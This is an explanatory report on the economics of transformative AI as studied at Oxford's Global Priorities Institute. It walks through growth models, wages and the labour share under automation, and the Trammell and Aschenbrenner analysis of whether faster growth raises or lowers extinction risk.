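# The Economics of Transformative AI at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, 2019 to 2024

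## The institute's economics work and the growth theory behind it

The economics of transformative AI is the study of what would happen to growth, wages and the division of income if machines could do most or all of the work that people now do. Part of its early literature came from the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a University of Oxford research institute that opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. Its researchers used philosophy, economics and later psychology to study how to do the most good, judged impartially, with limited resources. The institute's *History of GPI* covers AI and economic growth as one topic among many, alongside animal welfare, philanthropy and the ethics of the distant future.

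### Why an institute on doing good took up growth theory

The institute came to growth theory through longtermism, the view that the value of what people do today depends mainly on its effects on the very distant future. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2019), in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, made longtermism the institute's main focus. They contrasted it with mainstream economics and policy research, where most people think the far future is too hard to improve directly and rely on economic growth to take care of it.

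Greaves and colleagues were not sure that longtermists should simply promote growth, as the mainstream view implies. Growth makes every later generation richer, but the technology behind it may also bring nuclear accidents, engineered pandemics or a dangerous superintelligence, and one such catastrophe could permanently wipe out the gains. They asked whether growth in consumption and long-term wellbeing move in the same direction, and how economists should adapt growth models to weigh the benefits of growth against its dangers. Their 2019 research agenda had no separate section on AI, but they briefly mentioned machine intelligence, along with brain emulation and atomically precise manufacturing, as a technology likely to provoke moral conflict.

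That changed in steps. In version 2.1 of the agenda, of October 2020, Greaves and colleagues added a section on growth, population and inequality, and asked there whether rapid progress in AI would raise the growth rate. When the Global Priorities Institute later split the joint agenda into one for each discipline, AI got its own heading in economics. The Global Priorities Institute's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024), dated November of that year, has three sections that bear on this topic:

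- Under AI, the economics team asked how likely it is that tasks nobody manages to automate will hold back explosive growth, meaning growth about ten times faster than today's, or around 30% a year for the world economy. They also asked how to regulate a technology whose dangers become known only through its use, and what advanced AI would do to inequality and political power.
- Under catastrophes, they asked how much society should pay to make disasters less likely, and whether the yearly risk will fall as people grow richer and put more value on staying alive.
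- Under long-term welfare, they asked whether the economy will shift to a much faster or slower growth regime, and how growth itself affects the risk of catastrophe.

The worry about growth and danger is the same as in 2019, but AI is now treated as a possible cause of a new growth regime as well as a hazard. The word "longtermism", which headed the first half of the 2019 agenda, appears in none of the 2024 headings.

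### The papers

The institute's own staff wrote few of the relevant papers. The table marks staff and research affiliates, and leaves outside authors unmarked, as the Global Priorities Institute did in its final publication list. The first entry is an informal note recommended as reading in the 2020 agenda, and some of the later pieces appeared in journals or books.

| Piece | Date | Authors and standing | Question |
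|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare Implications of Accelerating Long-Run Consumption Growth | 2019 | Trammell (affiliate) | What is faster growth worth in the long run? |
| Economic Growth under Transformative AI | 2020 | Trammell (affiliate), Korinek (outside) | What would advanced AI do to growth, wages and the labour share? |
| Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk | 2022 | Pitsuwan (outside) | How do successive generations experiment when a trial can end in catastrophe? |
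| Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective? | 2023 | Alexandrie (staff), Eden (affiliate) | Does preventing extinction beat other ways of helping the future? |
| Existential Risk and Growth | 2024 | Trammell (affiliate), Aschenbrenner (outside) | Does faster growth make extinction more or less likely? |
| The A.I. Dilemma | 2024 | Jones (affiliate) | How much extinction risk is AI-driven growth worth? |
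| The Long-Run Relationship between Per Capita Incomes and Population Size | 2024 | Eden and Kuruc (affiliates) | Do larger populations end up richer or poorer? |
| Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices | 2024 | Campos-Martins (staff) | What do share prices reveal about risk from AI? |

Philip Trammell co-wrote the 2019 agenda and gave the institute as his address on the Trammell and Korinek paper, so he was more involved than the word "affiliate" suggests. He was then a doctoral student in economics at Oxford. Anton Korinek was at the University of Virginia, and still is.

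The list has about forty economics papers. Most concern population ethics, the discounting of future benefits, charitable giving, or how policymakers use evidence. Five are listed under AI. Only two of those, Trammell and Korinek's review and Charles Jones's paper, are about AI and growth, and neither has a staff author.

### One review, several texts

The best-known of these papers is *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020), which GPI first issued as Working Paper 8-2020 in October 2020. It surveyed other economists' models for two audiences: economists curious about talk of a technological "singularity", and believers in the singularity who lacked the tools of economics. Trammell and Korinek kept revising it, and the text now under the 2020 cover dates from February 2023. The versions differ so much that a reader who looks up a citation should check its date.

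In October 2023 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation whose working papers most economists follow, issued a version of Trammell and Korinek's review as Working Paper 31815, with part of the teaching material moved to an appendix. Trammell and Korinek revised the review much more heavily in September 2025, when they dropped most of the model-by-model survey and rebuilt the paper around two cases, the automation of production and the automation of research. The *Annual Review of Economics* published it in volume 18 in 2026. This was the review's fourth outlet, counting a discussion paper for the Centre for Economic Policy Research in London.

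The tone also changed. The early text opens with Herbert Simon's failed 1960 prediction that machines would soon replace all human labour, and Trammell and Korinek warned that a transformation was by no means certain on any particular timescale. By 2025, they began from the possibility that systems able to automate essentially all work were close.

### Output, wages and the labour share

Growth theory begins with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. In its simplest form output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings, software) and labour L:

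Y = F(K, L)

Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output. They also assume competition, under which a worker earns the output that one more worker would add, because a rival firm would outbid any employer who paid less. The labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers, is total wages divided by output. The rest goes to the owners of capital, whose share, α, has been about one third in rich countries.

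In 1957 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that in British and American data, output per person grew at a roughly constant rate over long periods and labour's share of income stayed roughly constant. Later researchers found the same in other industrial countries, and much of growth theory since has been designed to reproduce these "Kaldor facts". Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), puts American growth at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, enough to multiply income per person almost twentyfold.

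Neither regularity has to hold. Trammell and Korinek show that growth in world output per person has sped up greatly since 1500, and that steady 2% growth is specific to particular countries after the Industrial Revolution. In that 2023 version, they called AI transformative if it broke one or both of the Kaldor facts. In the 2025 revision, they instead defined it by its cause, as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital can drive growth on its own. This report uses the later definition.

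### Why labour has held growth back

Machines per worker have multiplied for two centuries, so it may seem odd that capital has not long since taken over as the engine of growth. The explanation lies in how easily capital can stand in for labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other, buyers raise the relative quantity they use by ε%. The substitution parameter carries the same information in a handier form:

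ρ = (ε − 1)/ε

It is 1 when the two inputs are perfect substitutes, 0 when ε is 1, and negative when ε is below 1.

Two inputs or goods are gross complements when ρ is below 0 and gross substitutes when ρ is above 0. Food and other goods are gross complements. When food was scarce, its price was so high that people spent a larger share of their income on it, and that share fell as food became plentiful. Factory-made goods are gross substitutes for handmade ones, and people spent a larger share of their income on factory-made goods as factories produced more of them. Likewise, as capital or labour becomes more plentiful relative to the other, its share of income rises if the two are gross substitutes and falls if they are gross complements.

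A standard formula with a constant elasticity makes this concrete. With equal weights on the two inputs it reads

Y = [½(AK)^ρ + ½(BL)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where A and B stand for the technology that makes capital and labour more productive. Set A and B to 1, hold labour at 100 units, and let capital grow a hundredfold:

| Capital | ρ = −1 (complements): output, labour share | ρ = 0: output, labour share | ρ = 0.5 (substitutes): output, labour share |
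|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100, 50% | 100, 50% | 100, 50% |
| 1,000 | 182, 91% | 316, 50% | 433, 24% |
| 10,000 | 198, 99% | 1,000, 50% | 3,025, 9% |

In the first case, output can never exceed 200, however many machines there are, because there aren't enough workers to operate them. Labour is the bottleneck, so nearly all the income goes to workers. In the last case, output keeps growing as machines are added, and the workers' share of income falls towards zero. In the middle case, known as Cobb-Douglas, the formula becomes Y = (AK)^α(BL)^(1−α), and the shares of income going to labour and capital stay constant.

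To judge which column is closest to the real economy, Trammell and Korinek rely on Sebastian Gechert and colleagues' 2022 review of the estimates, and conclude that ρ is at most 0 today. Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman have argued that capital and labour are already gross substitutes. Trammell and Korinek reply that, if so, growth should be accelerating and the labour share falling steeply.

Better machines do not avoid the bottleneck, because a machine that works twice as fast counts in the formula as two machines. If ρ is negative, improvements to capital alone would push the labour share up towards 100%. The actual share has fallen in recent decades, most of all in heavily automated industries, which is one reason economists model automation as more than an improvement in machines.

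Lasting growth has come from a rise in B, technology that lets one worker do what two did before. In the rich countries B has grown by about 2% a year. As long as people save enough, capital keeps pace with this enlarged workforce, output grows at the same rate, and the labour share stays constant, which accounts for both Kaldor facts. Inventors also have a reason to favour this kind of technology, because labour is the scarce input and an idea that makes each worker more productive earns more.

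### Where new technology comes from

So far B has grown by itself. Semi-endogenous growth theory, which goes back to a 1995 paper by Jones, makes progress depend on research. Write A for the general level of technology and L for the number of researchers. The growth rate of technology is then

g_A ∝ A^(−β) × L^λ

The parameter λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up technological progress, and it is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. With a fixed number of researchers and β above 0, the growth rate of technology falls toward zero. Steady growth requires a growing research workforce, and technology then advances at λ/β times the workforce's growth rate.

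The best-known estimate of λ/β, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in 2020, is about one third. At that value, a research workforce growing by 3% a year would sustain technological progress of only 1% a year, and each time technology doubled, maintaining the same rate of progress would require eight times as many researchers. This is broadly consistent with history, as the number of researchers has risen enormously while productivity growth has stayed flat or declined. Labour therefore limits the production of both goods and ideas. AI could in principle ease both limits, and the models in the review differ mainly in which one it eases.

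### Three shapes of growth

Growth is exponential when the growth rate is constant. For example, at 2% a year, output doubles about every 35 years. Growth is double-exponential when the growth rate grows at a constant rate, so that 2% becomes 4%, then 8%, at equal intervals. The growth rate eventually exceeds any limit, but output is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises so fast that the formula gives infinite output at a finite date.

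The simplest hyperbolic case is one where the growth rate is proportional to output. If the first doubling takes 25 years, the economy is then growing twice as fast and the next doubling takes 12½, the one after that 6¼, and so on. The intervals add up to 50 years, in which output doubles infinitely often. Three economies that all start at 2% stay close together for a generation and then part company:

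| Shape of growth | Output after 25 years (today = 1) | After 45 years | Growth rate in year 45 | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 2% a year | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2% | 7.4 |
| Double-exponential, rate rising by 2% a year | 1.9 | 4.3 | 4.9% | about 600 |
| Hyperbolic | 2 | 10 | 20% | infinite in year 50 |

"Explosive growth" refers to the speed of growth, and an economy on any of these growth paths could reach it. At 30% a year, output doubles in less than three years. The double-exponential economy in the table reaches that rate after about 135 years, and the hyperbolic one after 47. Earlier versions of the review use different terms. In a "Type I growth explosion" the growth rate rises without limit, and a "Type II" explosion is the hyperbolic kind.

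Trammell and Korinek acknowledge at the outset that no real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. They use the curves to describe growth only until land, energy or some other limit constrains it, a qualification that even exponential growth needs. Hyperbolic growth does have some precedent. In research they cite by Michael Kremer and David Roodman, human population before the industrial era followed a roughly hyperbolic path for much of a million years, as larger populations produced more ideas, which in turn supported more people.

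## How AI changes growth and wages in Trammell and Korinek's review

In the 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek first consider AI that automates only production, then only research, and finally both. Automating production speeds up growth and shrinks the labour share under almost any standard assumptions. The effect of automating research alone depends on quantities that economists have measured poorly or not at all.

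### Machines that can build machines

The simplest case is perfect substitution, where ρ is 1. The production function is then a sum:

Y = AK + BL

Machines produce AK and workers produce BL. Since firms can turn output into new machines, A is the number of machines one machine can build in a year. Each extra machine adds as much output as the last, however few workers there are. So if owners reinvest a constant fraction of what their machines produce, the stock of machines grows at a constant rate without new technology.

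Suppose that A is 0.4, that owners reinvest half of what their machines produce, and that workers spend all their wages. The stock of machines then grows by 20% a year. If machines start by producing 40 units of output and workers 60, the economy develops as follows:

| Year | Output of machines | Output of workers | Growth of total output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 8% | 60% |
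| 10 | 248 | 60 | 16% | 20% |
| 20 | 1,534 | 60 | 19% | 4% |
| 30 | 9,495 | 60 | 20% | 0.6% |

Workers earn as much in year 30 as they did at the start. Their share of income falls because the output of machines has grown more than two hundredfold. But if a machine produced only 5% of its own value each year, the same rate of reinvestment would give growth of only 2.5%.

Growth accelerates if A rises, because the growth rate is proportional to A. If A rises by 2% a year, a growth rate of 20% becomes 40% after 35 years, and output follows the double-exponential path. Inventors would also have a strong reason to work on A instead of B, since labour would no longer hold output back.

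Trammell and Korinek show that growth would probably keep accelerating even if people responded to their new wealth by saving less. They use a standard rule for how investors spread their spending over time, in which consumption grows at a rate of (r − ρ)/γ. Here r is the interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and γ is the curvature of utility, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. In this model r equals A. If A is 40%, ρ is 2% and γ is 2, investors choose consumption growth of 19% a year, and they choose faster growth as A rises. Saving could fall fast enough to prevent accelerating growth only if γ rose without limit as people got richer.

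Fast growth can coexist with a constant labour share in one special case, where machines build machines without human help but consumer goods still need both machines and workers, with ρ exactly 0 in their production. If the stock of machines grows by 20% a year and capital's share in consumer goods is one third, consumption grows by 6.7% a year and workers keep two thirds of the income from that sector. If ρ were slightly below 0, labour would again limit consumption, and if it were slightly above 0, the labour share would fall to zero. Trammell and Korinek therefore set the case aside.

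Full automation can arrive without robots getting cheaper, because ordinary growth raises wages until a robot that can do all of a worker's tasks is worth its price. In a model that Trammell and Korinek base partly on work by the economist Robin Hanson, with a capital share of one third, firms start building such robots when capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. If a robot cost $1 million, that would be $500,000 per worker. They conclude that rapid growth and a collapsing labour share will probably come at some point, whether or not current economic data show any sign of them.

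### Adding land

Machines also need materials, energy and space. Trammell and Korinek treat all natural resources as a single input in fixed supply, which they call land, and assume that it receives a constant share of income. On a steady path capital grows as fast as output. Its contribution to growth is therefore its income share α times the growth rate of output:

g_Y = g_A + α × g_Y, so g_Y = g_A/(1 − α)

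Here A stands for technology in general, and 1 − α is the share of income earned by everything that people cannot accumulate by saving. That share is about 67% today, when it covers labour and land, and would be about 5% after full automation, when it would cover only land. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is 1.5% a year before automation (1% / 0.67) and 20% a year afterwards (1% / 0.05).

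Land therefore prevents growth from accelerating forever, but still allows a large one-time increase in the growth rate. The increase is smaller when land's share is larger. Growth would be 10% a year with a share of 10%, and 5% with a share of 20%. Even with a share of 5%, technology would have to improve by 1.5% a year for growth to reach the 30% that counts as explosive. In a more detailed model that Trammell and Korinek described in their earlier text, Hanson assumed much faster progress, with the productivity of capital doubling every two years. Growth in his model jumps from 4.3% to 45% a year once robots become cheap enough to replace workers.

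Trammell and Korinek defend the low figure for land by noting that natural resources receive less than 5% of income today, with no clear upward trend. Humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. But this defence assumes that land's share of income stays constant. If land and other inputs are gross complements, land eventually replaces labour as the bottleneck. Output then stops growing, and nearly all income goes to landowners.

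### Why wages could rise or fall

The average wage is output per worker multiplied by the labour share, so it can rise or fall when output grows very rapidly and the labour share drops sharply.

If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for workers, wages rise. In the earlier example with ρ at 0.5, a hundredfold increase in capital cut the labour share from 50% to 9%, but output grew about thirtyfold, so total wages rose from 50 to 275. In general, when growth comes from more or better machines, wages are proportional to Y^(1−ρ), so workers gain less the closer ρ is to 1. With perfect substitution, their pay grows only if their own productivity, B, does.

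Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their original level once investors have supplied the newcomers with equipment. If the mix is different, both groups gain from trading with each other, and the total wages of the existing workers rise. Some existing workers may still lose, especially those who do what the newcomers do best and cannot switch to other jobs.

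Two mechanisms can make wages fall. One is that capital moves away from workers. Suppose the owners of capital can buy either robots that work alone or equipment that human workers use. When robots improve, equipment has to earn a higher return to attract investment, so owners provide less of it per worker, and each worker produces less. With a capital share of one third in the sector that employs people, wages are proportional to B divided by the square root of robot productivity. Robots that are four times as productive halve wages, unless B rises. To keep wages from falling, B has to grow at least half as fast as robot productivity. Trammell and Korinek call such progress in robots "labor-depleting", because it has the same effect as making workers less productive.

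The other mechanism is scarcity of land. As machines multiply, each machine and each worker has less land to work with. If land's share of income stays constant and all progress makes machines more productive, wages are proportional to Y^(1−ρ/α), where α is now the combined share of machines and workers. Wages rise only if ρ is below α. The table applies this formula to an economy whose output has grown a thousandfold:

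| Substitution parameter | Wages without land (start = 1) | Wages with land's share at 5% | Wages with land's share at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.5 | 32 | 26 | 13 |
| ρ = 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| ρ = 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If machines substitute perfectly for labor and production requires any land, wages tend to zero in the long run. But if land's share of income is 5%, wages fall only 30% while output grows a thousandfold, which would take about 38 years at 20% a year. Whether ρ is 0.5 or 0.9 matters far more, and nobody knows what ρ would be in an economy with such machines.

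Some demand for human workers may also survive because customers want a human to do the work. Korinek has suggested childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI systems as examples. Trammell and Korinek point out that horses and sailboats lost most of their former uses to engines, yet total spending on them has not fallen towards zero. They add that economic theory cannot predict how much people will pay for such old-fashioned services.

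### Automating research alone

Now suppose that production still needs workers but machines can do research. Technology originally advances according to

g_A ∝ A^(−β) × L^λ

When machines replace researchers, capital K takes the place of L. Capital grows in line with output, and output is proportional to AL as long as labour is the bottleneck in production. The formula becomes

g_A ∝ A^(−β) × K^λ ∝ A^(λ−β) × L^λ

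Better technology still makes the next idea harder to find, and β measures how much harder. But it also makes the economy richer, which funds more research machines, and λ measures how much those machines help. If λ is larger than β, each advance makes the next one come faster, and growth is hyperbolic. If λ is smaller, lasting growth still requires a growing population.

Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide estimate of λ/β is one third, well below the threshold. At that value, automating research raises the long-run growth rate of technology from one third to one half of the population growth rate, or from 0.33% to 0.5% a year if the population grows by 1% a year.

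Growth could still be much faster for a while. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain. The computing power of these chips has been doubling about every ten months, and five years at that pace would multiply it by 64. If λ/β is one third, multiplying research effort by 64 speeds up progress until technology is four times as advanced, when the growth rate returns to its original level. In the meantime, the virtual researchers might work out how to automate production, which would make the faster growth last.

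Trammell and Korinek also give several reasons to expect AI research to beat the one-third estimate:

- **Copies of the best researcher.** As the research workforce has grown, the average ability of researchers has declined. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu estimate that λ/β would be about three fifths without this decline, and a laboratory could avoid it by running many copies of its best model.
- **Larger minds.** Human researchers come in separate brains that exchange information slowly. Extra computing power can instead go into one larger, well-connected system, which may waste less effort and can consider more combinations of ideas at once.
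- **Hardware.** The efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves them. This implies a λ/β of about 5, provided that chipmakers have not relied on advances from other industries.
- **Software.** Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate that the computing power needed for a given AI capability has halved roughly every year. The number of AI researchers has grown somewhat more slowly than that, so λ/β for software is above 1.

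The last two estimates are high enough for explosive growth, but they come from the industries that make AI. Progress in medicine or construction also depends on other inputs. AI research may need information that only real economic activity can supply, such as what people learn on the job. In that case, the pace of the rest of the economy would limit progress even with a vast number of virtual researchers.

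Experiments that must run one after another are a further obstacle. Bloom and colleagues estimate only the ratio of λ to β, but the effect of adding researchers also depends on the size of each parameter. If λ is 1 and β is 3, 64 times as many researchers initially make progress 64 times as fast. If λ is 0.1 and β is 0.3, the ratio is the same, but they make it only about 1.5 times as fast. In the extreme case, both parameters are close to zero and progress has a maximum speed that no number of researchers can exceed. Automated research would then bring the economy closer to that maximum, and would accelerate growth further only if AI also raised the maximum.

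AI could also limit growth by weakening the incentive to invest in research. Companies pay for research because a better product earns them a temporary monopoly. If AI made the next improvement arrive almost at once, the monopoly would end before it had repaid the investment. Trammell and Korinek cite a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which partly automating research reduces growth for this reason.

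### Automating both

When machines can contribute to both production and research, better technology raises output, some of the output becomes new machines, and the machines produce more output as well as more technology. To find out when this loop accelerates, start from a production function in which capital has share α and the other inputs are fixed:

Y ∝ A × K^α

Since capital is proportional to output, K ∝ A × K^α, and therefore K ∝ A^(1/(1−α)). Substituting this into the formula for automated research gives

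g_A ∝ A^(−β) × K^λ ∝ A^(λ/(1−α) − β)

Growth is hyperbolic if the exponent is positive, that is, if

λ/(1 − α) > β

This is the earlier condition, λ > β, with λ multiplied by 1/(1 − α). The multiplier reflects the machines that produce further machines. At today's capital share of one third it is 1.5, which is too small if λ/β is one third. At that value 1 − α must be below one third, so the capital share has to exceed two thirds. The table gives the thresholds for all four estimates of λ/β:

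| Estimate of λ/β | Basis | Long-run technology growth with only research automated | Capital share needed for hyperbolic growth with automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Whole economy | 1/2 of population growth | above 2/3 |
| 3/5 | Whole economy, constant researcher ability | 3/2 of population growth | above 2/5 |
| above 1 | AI software | hyperbolic | any |
| about 5 | Computer chips | hyperbolic | any |

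Full automation of production raises the capital share far above these thresholds. If land receives 5% of income, capital receives 95% and the multiplier is 20. Growth is then hyperbolic for any λ/β above one twentieth. The dispute over whether this ratio is one third or 5 therefore hardly matters here, though it is important when AI automates only research. If research has a maximum speed because experiments must be run in sequence, growth still accelerates without limit when land is not a constraint, but it follows the double-exponential path.

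Resources could eventually slow this growth too. If land and energy are gross complements to machines, their share of income rises as machines multiply. With λ/β at one third, Trammell and Korinek's condition holds until resources receive a third of all income, compared with less than 5% today. They therefore expect a substantial period of accelerating growth even if growth must eventually slow.

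### How the conclusions changed

Trammell and Korinek used to give automating research a larger role than automating production. In the February 2023 text, they discussed a claim by Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern that AI able to do research would have far more radical effects than robots that replace workers, and wrote that this "appears to be correct". In the NBER version of October 2023, Trammell and Korinek were a little more cautious. They wrote that the most dramatic possibilities "may" come from automated research, though they still stated in the abstract that self-improving machines would speed growth further. By 2025, they had reversed the emphasis, describing automating production as the robust route to much faster growth, while automating research "may not produce it in isolation".

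The mathematics of the loop did not change between the February 2023 text and the 2025 revision. The 2023 text already contains the condition that λ must exceed β, in different notation. It also cites the estimate by Bloom and colleagues, but Trammell and Korinek discussed that estimate in a background chapter and did not check it against the condition. In the 2025 revision they checked it, and the economy-wide figure did not meet the condition. They still think automated research could produce a greater explosion than automated production with steady technological progress, but they now consider it more likely that automated research would have only a moderate effect on long-run growth.

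The earlier text also covered more ways AI could do economic harm. In a model by Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff, young people save half their wages and old people spend everything they own. Better robots lower wages, so the young save less, the economy accumulates less capital, and output eventually falls. Trammell and Korinek doubted this would happen in practice, because people who live mainly on wages currently save less than people who live mainly on capital income. The 2025 revision mentions this work only briefly.

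Trammell and Korinek don't assign their own probabilities to the scenarios in any of these versions. They work out what follows if ρ, α, λ and β take certain values, and words such as "likely" in their 2025 summary mostly describe what would happen once AI had automated production. In October 2023, they referred readers who wanted a probability to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who gave about a 50% chance that growth would become at least ten times faster if AI matched skilled humans at all cognitive tasks this century.

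## Whether faster growth makes extinction more or less likely

If AI speeds up growth, the world will also reach dangerous technologies sooner, which seems to make faster growth riskier. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner announced a draft in 2019 with a less obvious conclusion, that the risk of extinction, or of an equally permanent disaster, first rises and then falls as the economy grows. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and often apply it to pollution. Aschenbrenner was then a summer fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, with Trammell as his mentor.

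In *Existential risk and growth*, a draft that GPI issued as Working Paper 6-2020, Aschenbrenner (2020) suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to pay for safety. Scientists in his model choose between improving consumer goods and improving safety. Trammell later joined as co-author, and the two replaced this model with a simpler one in Working Paper 13-2024, *Existential Risk and Growth*. The December 2024 text (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) builds the argument in two steps.

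### Less time at each dangerous level

Suppose the hazard rate, the yearly probability of catastrophe given survival so far, depends only on the level of technology. The cumulative risk X is then the sum, over all levels, of the hazard rate times the number of years the world spends at that level. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−X).

For example, suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for 50 years and 0.2% a year for the next 50, after which technology makes the world safe. Cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, and the chance of survival is 86%. If technology advances twice as fast, each stage lasts 25 years and the chance of survival rises to 93%. People living through the faster pace might still think it a mistake, because the hazard rate doubles 25 years sooner.

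If technology stops at the first level, the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year forever, so the chance of survival is 37% after 1,000 years and below 1% after 5,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise argue that although the world of 1924 may have been safer than today's, returning to it would mean facing the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

All this assumes that technology eventually makes the world safe. If it doesn't, cumulative risk is infinite, and a temporary acceleration can make the catastrophe happen sooner but cannot change the final outcome. So in this model, someone may have reason to slow technology down if they care only about the next few generations, but never if they care only about long-run survival.

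### Why a richer society buys more safety

The second step gives a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who chooses what share x of possible consumption people keep. They give up the rest for safety, for instance by paying for pandemic detection or by banning a profitable but risky product. With A for the level of technology, the hazard rate is

hazard rate = k × A^p × x^q

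Here k is a constant, p measures how much technology adds to the danger, and q measures how much sacrifice reduces it. If p is 1 and q is 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard rate, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that doubled its technology and spent the entire gain on safety would consume as much as before at half the risk. Spending the gain this way lowers the risk whenever q is larger than p. If q were smaller, people could stay safe only by becoming poorer and poorer.

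At first the planner sacrifices nothing. People are poor, so they value extra consumption highly, and the future they would be protecting is worth less than it will be later. The hazard rate rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner begins to lower x and keeps two quantities equal:

C^(1−γ) = q × hazard rate × value of the future

The left side is the benefit of a small percentage increase in consumption C, and the right side is the cost of the extra danger. What happens next depends on γ, the curvature of utility. The table shows the effects of a fourfold increase in consumption in the long run:

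| γ | Benefit of 1% more consumption | Value of the future | Hazard rate | Can humanity survive forever? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | halves | hardly changes, as it is near its ceiling | halves | yes |
| 1 | stays the same | keeps growing slowly | falls, but too slowly | no |
| 0.5 | doubles | doubles | stays the same | no |

Long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1. If γ equals 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed, so the total hazard over time is infinite and the chance of survival falls toward zero. With the other values that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use in their simulation, that chance would halve each time t doubled. They cite several macroeconomic studies as evidence that γ is above 1.

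The result holds at any discount rate, so the planner does not need to care much about distant generations. Expecting future growth also helps reduce extinction risk, because people have more reason to protect a more valuable future now.

### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with γ = 1.5, p = 1, q = 2 and technology growing at 2% a year. Year 0 is 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers became possible, so year 75 is about the present. They choose k to make today's hazard rate about 0.1% a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change.

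The hazard rate rises to nearly 0.2% around year 100, when the planner first gives up consumption. In the long run, the share of consumption that people keep shrinks by 1.2% a year, so consumption grows by 0.8% a year, and the hazard rate falls by 0.4% a year. At that pace the hazard rate takes over 170 years to halve, so more than nine tenths of the risk from today onward comes after the peak. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%.

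A sudden ten-year leap in technology would remove the risk of the next ten years, about 0.011 of cumulative risk, and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small for ten years of progress, and it depends on a hazard rate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose for illustration. They also concede that having the planner spend nothing on safety until the peak is unappealing. A different formula would fix this without changing the long-run results.

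### When safety does not keep pace

The result can reverse if safety improves with time rather than with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard rate is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x falls as (1 + t)^(−2) regardless of A. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

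AI may be such a case if researchers need time to learn how to control AI systems and more capable systems don't shorten that time enough. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that can pause development and put its computing power into safety research. Using judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% if development continues at full speed. If the company does safety research first and then develops the same systems, the probability falls to 8%. This second figure assumes that safety research is barely productive enough for the policy to meet Gan's limits on monthly risk and delay. Nobody has measured how productive such research is, so the numbers only illustrate how much could depend on it.

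Bad policy is a more general problem. The planner in the model weighs the whole world's losses, but a government or company that takes a risk keeps much of the benefit and bears only part of the harm. In the 2019 discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter called Carl objected that countries, however rich, build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could overturn their result, but they argue that slowing technology lowers cumulative risk only if policy is bad enough for long enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. They do not estimate how bad policy is, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that it is far from optimal. Even with bad policy, slowing down may not help, because catastrophe may be certain at any speed if governments never improve. Delay helps most if governments'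 policies improve with time and experience rather than with wealth.

### When development itself is dangerous

Nuclear stockpiles are dangerous for as long as they exist. Other risks arise while a technology is being developed, for example during an experiment in a virology laboratory or the first run of an AI system with unknown effects. Slower progress spreads these risks over a longer period without necessarily reducing them. To model this, Trammell and Aschenbrenner multiply the hazard rate by the speed of technological progress raised to a power ζ.

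If ζ is 1, each advance carries the same risk at any speed. Moving twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years. If ζ is 2, perhaps because simultaneous experiments are harder to control, moving twice as fast doubles the total risk. In either case, stopping for good would remove the risk from all later advances.

Acceleration is safer when the planner responds to the danger. Once the planner is spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + q/(γ − 1), which is 5 at the values in the simulation. This high limit depends on the assumption that one safety measure protects against many experiments at once. That is true of monitoring wastewater for new viruses, but not of protective equipment, which each laboratory needs for itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not regard the model as a thorough study of such risks.

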